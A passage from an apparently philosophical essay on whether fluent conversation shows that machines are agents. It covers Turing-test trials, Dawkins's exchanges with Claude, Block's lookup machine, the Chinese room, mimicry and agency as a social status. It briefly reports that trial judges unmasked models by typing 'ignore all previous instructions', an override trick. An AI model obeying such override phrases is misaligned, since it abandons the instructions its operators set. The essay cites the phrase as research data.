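GPT-4.5's ratio is 1.8 or 0.37 depending on its instructions, so no single figure measures how well judges can spot it. Judges picked GPT-4o no more often than ELIZA (bottom two rows), though GPT-4o converses far better. Some who chose ELIZA said that it was sarcastic, or that an AI would not be so rude. They knew how an AI assistant usually sounds, and ELIZA didn't sound like one.

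Outside the laboratory, we rarely compare a person and a machine side by side, so the trial with one hidden player is a better guide. Judges in that trial called 67% of people and 54% of GPT-4 players human, so a verdict of "human" multiplies the odds that a player is a person by about 1.24. Suppose that nine out of ten people who write to you on a dating site are real and the rest are programs like GPT-4. The odds that a new correspondent is real are then 9 to 1. If you chat for five minutes and decide that it is a person, the odds rise to about 11 to 1, and the probability rises from 90% to 92%. If the programs were all as clumsy as ELIZA, the same verdict would raise the probability to about 96%.

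A judge's verdict of "person" was much stronger evidence when only people could hold a conversation. If a judge recognised 99 people in 100, and mistook something else for a person once in a million times, that verdict would be 990,000 times as likely for a person as for anything else. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the ratio depends on false alarms being rare. Conversational machines have lowered the ratio because judges now accept many machines as people and have also begun to reject real people.

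All these ratios compare people with particular machines. They would compare agents with non-agents only if the machines were not agents, which the trials did not test.

### What the judges went by

Most judges in the three-party trials made small talk. Judges asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because the models had trained on a great deal of writing about such experiences. In the 2024 trial, judges who asked these questions were right 75% of the time, but the results are hard to compare because the game and most of the models were different.

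Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the players to "ignore all previous instructions", a common trick for getting a language model to abandon its prompt. Few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. A player's ignorance was also a good sign that it was human. Turing expected something like this when he suggested that a machine should make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid giving itself away.

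Judges who said they knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, were no more accurate than the others. Jones and Bergen report that judges in earlier three-party trials did much better, detecting older language models more than 90% of the time.

A trial in Finland shows that a mistaken belief about machines can make a judge do worse than guessing. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because it would have been trained on less Finnish text and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Each judge questioned a person and the model in writing, with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

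Many judges believed that only a person would write colloquial Finnish. They gave this as their reason for 23 of the judgments they made during the games, of which two were right and 15 were wrong. In earlier games, where people tried to pass as members of a group they didn't belong to, language was the most reliable clue. Here it misled judges because they had not realised that the model could write colloquially.

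Thirty-six games are too few to show that judges can't tell the model from a human. The results are compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong, and equally with the reverse. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, so that length would not reveal which answer was the model's. They acknowledge that this may have helped the model.

The Finnish trial weakens one reservation about the American ones. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Bergen told PsyPost models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own prompt, and added only the instruction about length. The model came up with the persona of a young Finn who writes in incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids lists.

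Other forms of conversation give the judge different amounts of evidence. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a bot. They correctly identified the bots 60% of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real group discussions with simulated ones but could not ask questions. They picked out the real discussion 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the simulated one, and 56% of the time when Llama 3 had.

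People can still tell machines from humans more easily in speech than in text, or could until very recently. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations. Listeners judged human speakers to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, compared with 38% and 37% for the best machine. In English, that makes humans about 2.3 times as likely as the machine to be judged human, whereas the ratio for typed conversation with GPT-4 was 1.24. Someone phoning a bank could therefore learn more about whether they are talking to a machine from the sound of the voice than from the words, though the systems tested included models as old as GPT-4o.

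### When people know that it is a machine

A judge in Turing's game who attributes a human mind to the machine is mistaken about what he is talking to. Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was talking to a machine. Most people who talk to chatbots know this too, so we also need to know what people conclude when nobody has deceived them.

Leila Takayama, who studies how people deal with robots, distinguishes how an object seems to people in the moment from what they say about it on reflection. They may respond to it as an agent while using it but deny that it is one when asked. The economist Yanis Varoufakis gives everyday examples in *AI and the false consciousness trap* (2026). He writes that he caught himself telling a mechanic that his boat's battery "gave its last breath", and that he is almost convinced his printer has it in for him.

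In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues found a similar split between how people behaved and what they said. People who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did. They behaved as if they were sparing its feelings, but denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

Their denial was probably sincere. Two lines can look unequal even to somebody who has just measured them and found them equal, and a computer could similarly seem to have feelings to somebody who believes it has none. If so, polite behaviour alone doesn't show that a person believes anything false. The impression can still matter, since somebody may tell a secret to a machine that merely seems sympathetic.

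Children sometimes credit a robot with feelings even after thinking about it. In *"Robovie, you'll have to go into the closet now"*, Kahn and colleagues (2012) had children and teenagers chat and play a guessing game with a humanoid robot called Robovie. An experimenter then interrupted the robot's turn and said it had to go into a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and that it was afraid of the dark inside, but the experimenter put it away anyway.

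In interviews afterwards, most of the children said Robovie was intelligent, had feelings and could be their friend. Many thought it should not have gone into the closet. But most also thought people could buy and sell it, and few thought it should have a vote. The teenagers credited it with less than the younger children did.

Hidden operators controlled Robovie, so the purpose behind its protest was human, as was the purpose behind the furry object's behaviour in Johnson's experiment. Even so, the children's answers suggest that they did not draw a single line between persons and property. Kahn and his colleagues wondered whether such robots might become a new category.

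### Two kinds of mind

When people say that a machine has a mind, they may mean that it can think or that it can feel. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked people to compare characters such as a baby, a dog, a robot, an adult and God, two at a time, and say which was more capable of things like feeling pain or making plans. The answers varied along two main dimensions, which the researchers called experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain and joy, while agency included self-control, memory, planning and communication.

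People rated the baby high on experience and low on agency, and gave the robot some agency but hardly any experience. They also tended to link experience with a right not to be harmed, and agency with responsibility for one's actions. "Agency" here refers to a group of mental abilities, and the kitchen robot that collects cans would score very low on it.

The children attributed much more feeling to Robovie than the adults in the survey attributed to their robot. Age may be part of the reason, but the children had also met Robovie and heard it say it was frightened, while the adults had only read about their robot.

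Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked American adults how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. A majority rated it above the bottom of the scale. Participants also expected other people to rate it higher than they did themselves. People who used ChatGPT more tended to give it higher ratings. Using it might make people see a mind in it, or people who already see one might enjoy using it more.

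Somebody who marks a point just above the bottom of the scale may mean only that she can't rule out that ChatGPT is conscious, so this result doesn't mean that most Americans think it is. In a survey published in 2025, Anthis and colleagues asked American adults directly whether any existing AI was sentient, and only a minority said yes.

### Dawkins and Claudia

The biologist Richard Dawkins knew that he was talking to a machine, and on reflection he decided that it was conscious. *When Dawkins met Claude* (Dawkins 2026), published by UnHerd on 2 May, treats the Turing test as a test of consciousness. Dawkins argues that the longer and more searching the interrogation, the more convinced we should be that whatever passes it is conscious. He gave Anthropic's model Claude Turing's request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and it produced one within seconds, followed by versions in Scots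 and Gaelic. When he asked what it was like to be Claude, it replied that it did not know with any certainty whether it had an inner life. His verdict, which Varoufakis quotes, was "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

Dawkins also wrote that he totally forgot these systems were machines while talking to them, according to Gizmodo's *The father of memetics has become a meme about AI psychosis*. In *Dawkins convinced by the ghosts in the machine*, Brown (2026) remembers Daniel Dennett predicting in 2004 that people would one day call computers conscious because they were good company, and that philosophers would have to work hard to maintain the difference.

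Dawkins had asked for an interrogation that was prolonged, rigorous and searching. *The Claude Delusion*, a reply in the magazine Defector, points out that his own lasted "nearly two days" and questions whether his method was rigorous. He also wasn't playing Turing's game, since he knew he was talking to a machine and had no human to compare it with. Most of what impressed him, such as its ability to write sonnets and follow a difficult conversation, belongs to the dimension that Gray and her colleagues called agency, so he needed a further argument to conclude that the machine has experience.

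Dawkins argued from evolution, asking what consciousness is for if these systems can do so much without it. But a machine's success without consciousness would show only that there is more than one way to acquire these abilities. Consciousness could still help animals, just as feathers help birds to fly even though aeroplanes fly without them.

Three days after the first essay, Dawkins (2026) published letters between two separate conversations with Claude, which he had named Claudia and Claudius. He wrote that he found it extremely hard not to treat them as genuine friends. To check for flattery, he had asked one new copy of Claude whether Donald Trump was the worst American president and another whether he was the best. Both gave similar, non-committal answers. When he told Claudia about this, it said it was "embarrassed" by the other copies. In its first letter, Claudia wrote that no serious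 scholarly measure supported calling Trump the best.

This frankness would be better evidence of an independent mind if Dawkins had also tried the experiment as a user who admired Trump. He had already told Claudia that the copies' caution reminded him of a cabinet minister hiding his own opinions, and Claudia dismissed that caution in its letter as "the Cabinet minister's hedge".

The two correspondents, Claudia and Claudius, also agree a good deal, but they aren't independent witnesses. They came from the same training, had talked to the same man, and read each other's letters before replying, whereas Prince Maurice at least questioned his interpreters separately.

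## Is fluent speech still evidence of agency?

Dawkins concluded from what Claude wrote to him that it was conscious. Much of our evidence about what people think and want also comes from what they tell us. Anyone who accepts speech as evidence in people but not in machines needs a reason for the difference.

### Turing's reply to Jefferson

Turing (1950) replied to a lecture that the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had given the year before. Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written the poem. He called merely signalling a feeling "an easy contrivance".

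Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man, so nobody could know that anyone else had a mind. Instead of arguing about this, people usually adopt what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing also pointed out that examiners already use conversation to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by heart. He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine answers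 that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought Jefferson would not call this an easy contrivance, since a recording of a sonnet could not answer such questions.

Turing also explained why people doubted machines so strongly. They had seen thousands of machines, each built for a narrow purpose and with little variety in its behaviour, and concluded that all machines must be like that. In terms of the odds formula, he thought people had set their prior odds from a poor sample. He was right about what machines could do, since language models can now handle questions like the examiner's.

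We have evidence about other people beyond their words, even when they are pen-pals, because we know that they are beings like us. Turing showed that Jefferson could not fairly demand certainty about machines when he did not demand it about people, but this does not establish that the evidence is equally good in both cases.

### What a few questions can reveal

Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test in *Can Machines Think?* (1985). In *Turing Tests*, a message to a mailing list for AI researchers, Firschein (1986) reported Dennett's complaint that people had misunderstood and misused the test.

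Dennett compared the Turing test to a quick test for a great city. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them without preparing for the test will almost certainly offer much else.

A question about a pronoun can work in the same way. Dennett borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee refused a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. "They" must be the group, but if you change "advocated" to "feared", "they" becomes the committee. Grammar doesn't settle who "they" are, so you have to know what committees are for and why one might refuse a permit. The question therefore tests knowledge of what people want.

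Dennett's comparison works only if nobody has prepared for the test. A small town could pass by borrowing a Rembrandt for the day, and a language model could pass because its training text includes many published tests, including sentences of Winograd's kind. An examiner can avoid this problem by writing new questions. A model that answers them correctly has the broad knowledge Dennett wanted to detect, though it could have that knowledge without any goals of its own.

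In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett later compared the Turing test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it obvious whether the ball went through. The trials have been less clear-cut. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 passed with one set of instructions and failed with another.

### Predicting a speaker from its goals

Dennett's intentional stance offers a more direct argument that a fluent machine can be an agent. He distinguished it from two other ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you work out its behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, you assume it will do what its designer built it to do, as when you rely on an alarm clock to ring at seven.

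You can't predict a chess program's moves by tracing its electrical states, and its code is too complicated to follow during a game. But if you assume that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, you can predict that it will move the queen. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that having beliefs and desires is just being a system that people can reliably predict in this way.

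The same reasoning applies to the voice on the bank's helpline. If you assume that it wants to confirm who you are and believes you gave last year's date, you can predict that it will ask again, and that it will rephrase the question if you misunderstand. Knowing that the program picks likely tokens is much less useful, because working out which tokens are likely would take an enormous calculation. Attributing beliefs and desires to the program therefore improves your predictions, which it did not do for the thermostat.

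One sensible reply is not enough to show that a model has a preference. If you ask it which of two jobs it would prefer and then ask again with the jobs in the opposite order, it may change its answer. Attributing a preference to it would then be a poor way to predict what it says next. On Dennett's view, the attribution is correct only if it keeps predicting well as the wording and circumstances change, so a long and varied conversation is much better evidence than a fluent paragraph.

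Dennett was wary of conversational machines, although his argument seems to favour them. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), he warned that people find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly, and called for laws against making machines that pass for people. This is consistent with his earlier view that a system can have beliefs and desires without being a person, as a chess program does by his standard.

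### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He describes a machine that would have this capacity without being intelligent.

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A team of programmers could therefore, in principle, list every conversation in which one party talks sensibly throughout. They might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
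3. A simple machine could store the list. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further remark, it finds a conversation that matches everything said so far.
4. This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

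Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Block objects only to particular methods, such as looking everything up, and doesn't claim that an intelligent being must work as we do. He thinks that if Martians talked and traded with us for years, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent on finding that their minds worked differently.

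His argument about intelligence also applies to agency. Suppose the machine asks the judge to stay for tea and tries a different approach when the judge refuses. It seems to be pursuing a goal, but the programmers worked out both approaches in advance. The machine is like Heider and Simmel's film, except that it stores a vast number of possible sequences instead of one.

Such a list would be impossibly large. Suppose the judge can choose from only 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, and the machine stores one reply for every course the conversation could take. It needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, 1,000 × 1,000 for the second, and 1,000*ⁿ* for the *n*th.

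| Turn | Replies needed for that turn | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | |
| 2 | 10⁶ | |
| 4 | 10¹² | roughly the count of internal numbers in a very large language model |
| 27 | 10⁸¹ | more than the atoms in the observable universe, at about 10⁸⁰ |

Block gives a much larger figure. He assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

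Block does not think this damages his argument, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, and it isn't one. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. He compares it to a man who repeats love poetry to a woman as somebody whispers him the lines. Reciting is a different act from speaking for oneself. But the woman can't tell which he is doing until she finds out where the words come from, so Ben-Yami seems to have conceded most of what Block wanted.

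The calculation does matter if we treat speech as a sign of agency rather than part of its definition. A sign's likelihood ratio depends on the non-agents we might meet, and nobody will meet Block's machine. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that the longest conversation such a machine could manage is too short to count as a Turing test. A language model that stored its replies in a list would run out of room at about the fourth turn, even if it could fit a whole reply into a single number. A model that still replies sensibly at the fiftieth turn must be producing its replies by some more general method.

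Block noticed that a smaller machine might do nearly as well. Real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a fairly short list combined with ELIZA's tricks might pass for one of them. Undergraduates and online judges picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of games, which gives his idea some support. This is a problem for short chats with inattentive judges, and a patient examiner could avoid it by asking follow-up questions.

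### The Chinese room

A machine that uses a general method could still lack understanding. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he returns answers as good as a native speaker's by matching the symbols' shapes and following the rules, but he understands no Chinese. Since he has everything a program could give a computer, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

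The man in the room is certainly an agent, but not the one the people outside think they are talking to. If they ask where to eat and he follows the rules and passes out a slip recommending a noodle shop, he hasn't recommended anything, because he doesn't know that the subject is food. His only goal may be to finish his shift.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the slips of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because he might say no when asked in English whether he likes noodles, while the rules he had memorised produced a yes to the same question in Chinese. To predict both answers, you would need two separate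 sets of likes and beliefs, only one of them his. Someone who accepts Dennett's view could say that the memorised rules had given rise to a second agent.

Searle thought that a machine would need the same causal powers as a brain in order to think. He believed that brain states have a special connection to the things they are about, but as an essay in Aeon objects, this connection is as suspicious as experiences that nobody can describe. His argument also doesn't rule out minimal agency. The kitchen robot doesn't understand what a can is, but it still pursues cans. At most, the Chinese room shows that a fluent speaker might not mean what it says. That matters for the stronger kinds of agency, which require making promises and giving one's reasons.

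### Mimicry

Block's and Searle's machines are imaginary, but developers do train language models to produce the kinds of things people write. This leads to a simpler argument.

1. When a person says that she wants to finish a job, she usually says so because she does.
2. Developers train a language model on text in which people constantly say such things.
3. The model would therefore probably say that it wanted to finish the job whether or not it had any such goal.
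4. So its saying this tells us very little about whether it has the goal.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober use an argument of this kind against inferring consciousness in robots. They start from mimicry, where one species has a feature because it resembles a feature of another. Hoverflies, for example, have yellow and black stripes because birds have learned to avoid wasps. The stripes come with a sting in wasps, but hoverflies have no sting.

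Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, in *What Has Feelings?* (2023), describe a similar difficulty, which they call gaming. Researchers who study pain in animals look for signs such as tending a wound. A crab that shows these signs did not learn them from human writing, but a language model can produce them because it has trained on huge amounts of human writing about pain. The argument does not depend on the model having intentions, although "gaming" may suggest a deliberate trick.

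Both arguments were about consciousness, but they apply to agency in the same way. Suppose 95% of models with goals, and 90% of models without any, would say they wanted to finish the job. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. If you gave a model a 20% chance of having goals before it said this, your estimate would rise to about 21% afterwards. These numbers are invented, but any two percentages that are close together would have much the same effect.

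The result barely changes your estimate of whether the machine has agency, so mimicry can't prove that agency is absent. The viceroy butterfly, for example, tastes foul to birds, though biologists long used it as a textbook case of a harmless mimic because its orange and black wings resemble those of the foul-tasting monarch. In 1991 David Ritland and Lincoln Brower removed the wings from viceroys and fed the bodies to blackbirds, which found them about as unpalatable as monarchs. The viceroy was unpalatable even though its wings had been poor evidence of that.

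A model's denials of agency are equally weak evidence. Developers can train a model to output "I am only a program with no wants" whether or not this is true.

Children also learn to say "I want" by copying adults, but the argument does not apply to them in the same way. A toddler reaches for biscuits, and screams when somebody takes them away, long before she can ask for one. Her parents already know that she wants things, and can check her words against what she does.

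A better objection is that some things are hard to imitate without actually doing them. To predict the next move in the written record of a chess game, a program has to work out something about the position on the board. To continue the speech of somebody who is trying to sell a car, it may have to keep track of what the seller wants and how the buyer is responding. This weakens the third step of the argument, more so for an hour of persistent and well-judged bargaining than for a sentence like "I want to finish the job", which anybody can copy. But a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting to kill anyone, so even an hour of good bargaining doesn't prove that the program wants to make the sale.

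### How speech could count again

Ritland and Brower tested whether viceroy butterflies taste bad to birds by removing the wings, which birds might have learned to avoid by sight. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a similar test for machines, in which researchers would keep an AI system from learning what people say about consciousness and then see whether it arrived at such ideas by itself. To test for agency, researchers could remove all talk of wanting and trying from the training text. If the model still began to describe itself as having aims, it could not have copied the description. But almost everything people write mentions what somebody wants, so there might not be enough text left to teach the model to talk.

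It is easier to change how a model tends to behave and see whether its descriptions of itself change too. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of choosing the riskier of two options, without including any description of this tendency. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. A model with the opposite training would not have said this, so in this case the descriptions carried information about the model.

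But the training might have worked by getting the model to play a reckless character. Such a character would take gambles and describe itself as bold, so its words would fit its behaviour without being a report on the underlying model. To decide between these explanations, we need to know what "I" refers to when a model uses it.

### Who is speaking?

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. The training text contains many kinds of people, and the model can continue a conversation as any of them. The developers' instructions and further training make it favour one part, usually a helpful assistant.

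Shanahan and his colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how a chatbot differs from a human actor. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. A plain chatbot says it has thought of an object but has not settled on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when you give up, it names an object that fits them all. If you regenerate that last reply, it may name a different object that also fits. A model that can keep private notes could settle on an object at the start by writing it down.

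Shanahan and his colleagues also deny that there is a real speaker with its own opinions behind the roles a chatbot plays. An actor who stops playing Hamlet still has desires of his own, whereas on their account a chatbot that stops playing the assistant can only play another character.

Several things might be an agent in a conversation, but the trained model is a poor candidate. As a stored file it does nothing. When it runs, it may be helping one person write a complaint to a bank while answering complaints for the bank in another conversation, so it would be hard to say what the model itself wants.

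A running copy of the model at least does something. But a company may process consecutive messages in a conversation on computers in different cities. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Birch uses this to argue that people who feel they are talking to one lasting companion are under an illusion. Often only the text of the conversation carries over from one message to the next.

The character has the most recognisable goals, and people often treat it as the one they know. In *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, Strasser (2024) mentions users of the companion app Replika who felt they had lost their best friend after a 2023 update. They still had the app and the account, so they must have been attached to something the update changed. But Hamlet has goals too, and nobody thinks he is an agent in the world outside the play.

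In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers suggests that users talk to something close to the individual conversation. He says that it has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning that people can interpret its behaviour as though it had beliefs and desires. He does not claim that it has them in the full sense.

This seems the most promising answer for minimal agency. Jones and Bergen instructed a model to play a young person and convince a judge that it was human. If the judge grew suspicious, the model could joke about it or change the subject. Its instructions and the conversation so far described the goal and the situation, and the model used them to produce its next reply. The model and this text together might meet the minimal definition for five minutes, although neither would alone. It doesn't matter that the young person was made up, because the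 model still produced the replies, just as an actor who plays a waiter in a real restaurant still brings you soup.

If a bank's automated helpline promises a customer, "I'll ring you back on Friday", the conversation that produced those words will be over by then. The customer will get the call only if the bank has a system that records such promises and acts on them.

### Agency as a status

Some sociologists think we should stop looking for the agent inside the machine. In *The Matrix of AI Agency*, Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024) argue that agency is a social status that a society grants and monitors. They describe it as a licence to issue actions. Similarly, you need certain abilities to get a driving licence, but you have one only because an authority gave it to you.

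Timaite and Castelle develop a related view from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency as having two sides. One is flexibility, the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. The other is accountability, which means that other people can praise or blame an agent and ask for its reasons, and that they recognise its rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle object to Symons and Abumusab's account because it still treats agency as something an individual has, even if it comes in several kinds.

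If agency is whatever people treat as agency, fluent speech can create it. People thank a machine that talks well, blame it and ask for its reasons, and on this view that treatment makes it an agent. Its speech could therefore never mislead them about whether it is one.

If being an agent were only a matter of being treated as one, nobody could be wrong about what is an agent. Hoffmann's Nathaniel would have been right that the automaton Olympia was an agent for as long as he and the guests at the tea parties believed it. A society that denied agency to its slaves would have been right too. The view also leaves unclear what people are doing when they treat something as an agent.

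Both groups of theorists can reject so simple a version. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged banknote is mistaken in treating it as money, because what counts as money depends on the practice of a whole community and its institutions. Likewise, one person's belief that a chatbot is an agent would not make it one. Timaite and Castelle find much discussion of "agents" in current AI but little actual agency. They ask whether you would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return, or consider it truly answerable for a mistake. They think such questions still sound absurd, and that AI agency will make sense only when people consistently hold machines accountable or the law does.

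This answers the objection about Nathaniel but not the one about slavery, because a whole community can be wrong about who is an agent. Critics of slavery said that enslaved people already acted for reasons of their own and that the law ignored this, rather than asking for a new status to be invented.

Timaite and Castelle also rely on facts about the machines themselves. They say that blaming a current model would be inconsequential because it does not keep learning, and that the explanations it gives afterwards may not reflect what produced its earlier answers. If these are the reasons we should not hold a machine to account, whether it deserves the status depends partly on how it works.

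Strasser suggests that people may not have to treat a machine as either a tool or a full partner. She calls conversations with language models "quasi-social" and compares them to interactions between adults and small children, where one side supplies most of the skill. In the most minimal case, only the human feels committed to the shared task. She prefers a scale of degrees to a third category between tools and partners, which she warns would replace one unclear boundary with two.

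The idea of a granted status works best for legal questions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies could use talk of AI agency to avoid blame in this way. The tribunal could decide who should pay without deciding whether the chatbot had goals, because the website belonged to the airline either way.

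## Can agency be found in a system's causes?

The tribunal in British Columbia traced responsibility for a chatbot's statements back to the airline that used it, Air Canada. Adrian Wyard proposes a similar way to look for agents, which is to trace an event's causes backwards and see where they end. By his test, if they end inside a thing, that thing is an agent. A machine can't do better on this test by speaking fluently.

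### Where the trail ends

Wyard, in *Techniques for Identifying Agency*, starts with three struts of equal length, loosely joined to form a triangle. The triangle is rigid, so pushing one corner moves the whole frame at once, and you have to look outside the frame to explain why it moved. With four struts, pushing a corner moves three of them and leaves the fourth in place, which changes the frame's shape. Wyard calls this ability of the parts to move relative to one another an internal degree of freedom. To predict the new shape, you need to know how the parts were arranged before the push as well as how hard the push was.

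Wyard thinks that some of the causation in a frame occurs at its joints. He would like to graph how much each part of any system contributes, from single components up to the whole. He admits that the frames are a crude analogy, and a four-strut frame still does nothing until somebody pushes it.

Wyard, in *Agency in Machines, Biology, and Humans*, then ranks things by how much they cause. A pebble, which has no moving parts, ranks lowest. It becomes a tool when a person uses it. Machines such as looms, whose jointed parts can take different positions, come next, followed by "autonomous machines" such as steam engines and then "intelligent machines" such as computers.

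According to Wyard, in *Machines and Beings*, we have located agency when causal chains disappear, for all practical purposes, inside a complex object. The object must have so many parts free to vary that we can't reliably follow what happens inside it with our instruments. His best example is the human brain and body. Suppose a colleague gets up and opens a window. You can trace the window's movement to her hand, and her hand's movement to her nerves, but you can't trace the causes any further through billions of brain cells. The stuffy air had something to do with it, but doesn't fully explain her action, since everyone else in the room was breathing the same air and stayed seated.

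Wyard argues in *Digital Computers will Always be Machines* that digital computers fail the test because they are fully deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and input always produce the same result. We can therefore trace anything a computer does, after the fact, to its programmer, to a stimulus from its surroundings, or to both. Wyard applies this argument to the chess computer Deep Blue, and sees a huge gulf between the most powerful computers and even the lower animals.

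He is less sure about robots. Wyard, in *Embodied Robotics and Emergent Behaviors*, describes how Rodney Brooks gave robots a few basic responses to their surroundings and no elaborate model of the world. The robots did surprisingly well. Such a robot's behaviour depends partly on its wheels and the floor, so its path may be hard to trace. But the difficulty may come only from an uneven carpet, which is a poor reason to call the robot an agent.

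Wyard raises the main objection himself, which is that some people might call his rule "a cheap trick". The search for agency stops at human minds only while we don't know how the parts of a brain work. If we learned more, we might have to move agency down to those parts, and eventually find only physics and chemistry. Wyard doubts this will happen, and adds that he doesn't know how to deal with a picture of the world without agents. That is a reason to hope the objection fails, but it doesn't answer it.

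Wyard's rule goes wrong when we are ignorant of a system's causes. It would make the weather an agent, because nobody can trace this afternoon's gust of wind to its causes a month ago. The atmosphere has too many independently moving parts for our instruments to follow.

### Two answers about one model

Wyard calls computers machines because they are deterministic and because we can trace what they do. Both were true of Deep Blue, and an engineer could explain one of its moves by the positions it had examined and how it scored them.

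If a developer runs a large language model twice on the same text, with the same random numbers and with the hardware doing its sums in the same order, the model picks the same tokens both times. It therefore counts as a machine if determinism is the test.

Suppose you want to know why the model recommended one hotel over another. If it has a trillion internal numbers and uses each of them once to choose a token, a person who checked one multiplication a second would need more than 30,000 years for a single token. She would still not know which parts of the training text had led to the recommendation. Researchers have tools that reveal some of what goes on inside a model, but nobody can follow the whole route from its training to a particular word. The model is too complex for its causal chain to be traced in practice, so it counts as an agent by the criterion of untraceability.

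Wyard could reply that a computer can record every step it takes, whereas no instrument can do this for a brain. The computer's record would trace the model's behaviour to causes outside it, namely the prompt, the random numbers and the training. This reply would preserve his verdict, but "traceable" would then mean only that somebody could make a complete record. A person would therefore stop being an agent if neuroscientists ever made such a record of her brain, even though nothing about her had changed.

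He could also rely on determinism alone. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes the philosopher Helen Steward's view that agency is incompatible with determinism and that most animals, if not all, have agency. Most people who hold such views conclude that, because agents exist, the world cannot be fully determined. If Steward is right, a deterministic program is not an agent, however complicated it is. But a lack of determinism can't be enough to make a program an agent. A developer could use a Geiger counter to supply the model's random numbers, and it would be strange if that made the voice on the helpline an agent.

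### What the designers cannot explain

In the 1840s the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a test named after her. They complained that the Turing test encourages trickery, since people who build programs to pass it know that they have only tried to fool the judges. Their test therefore depends on what the builders know.

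To pass the Lovelace test, a machine has to produce something, such as a story or a piece of music, that nobody engineered it to produce. meghan elizabeth's *The Lovelace Test Is Better Than the Turing Test At Detecting AI*, a summary on the website Slashdot, adds that the result can't be a hardware fluke and that the designers must be unable to explain how their original code led to it. Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* points out that surprise is not enough, because programs often surprise their programmers. The test depends on whether the programmer can explain the result afterwards, which is close to Wyard's idea of tracing causes after the fact.

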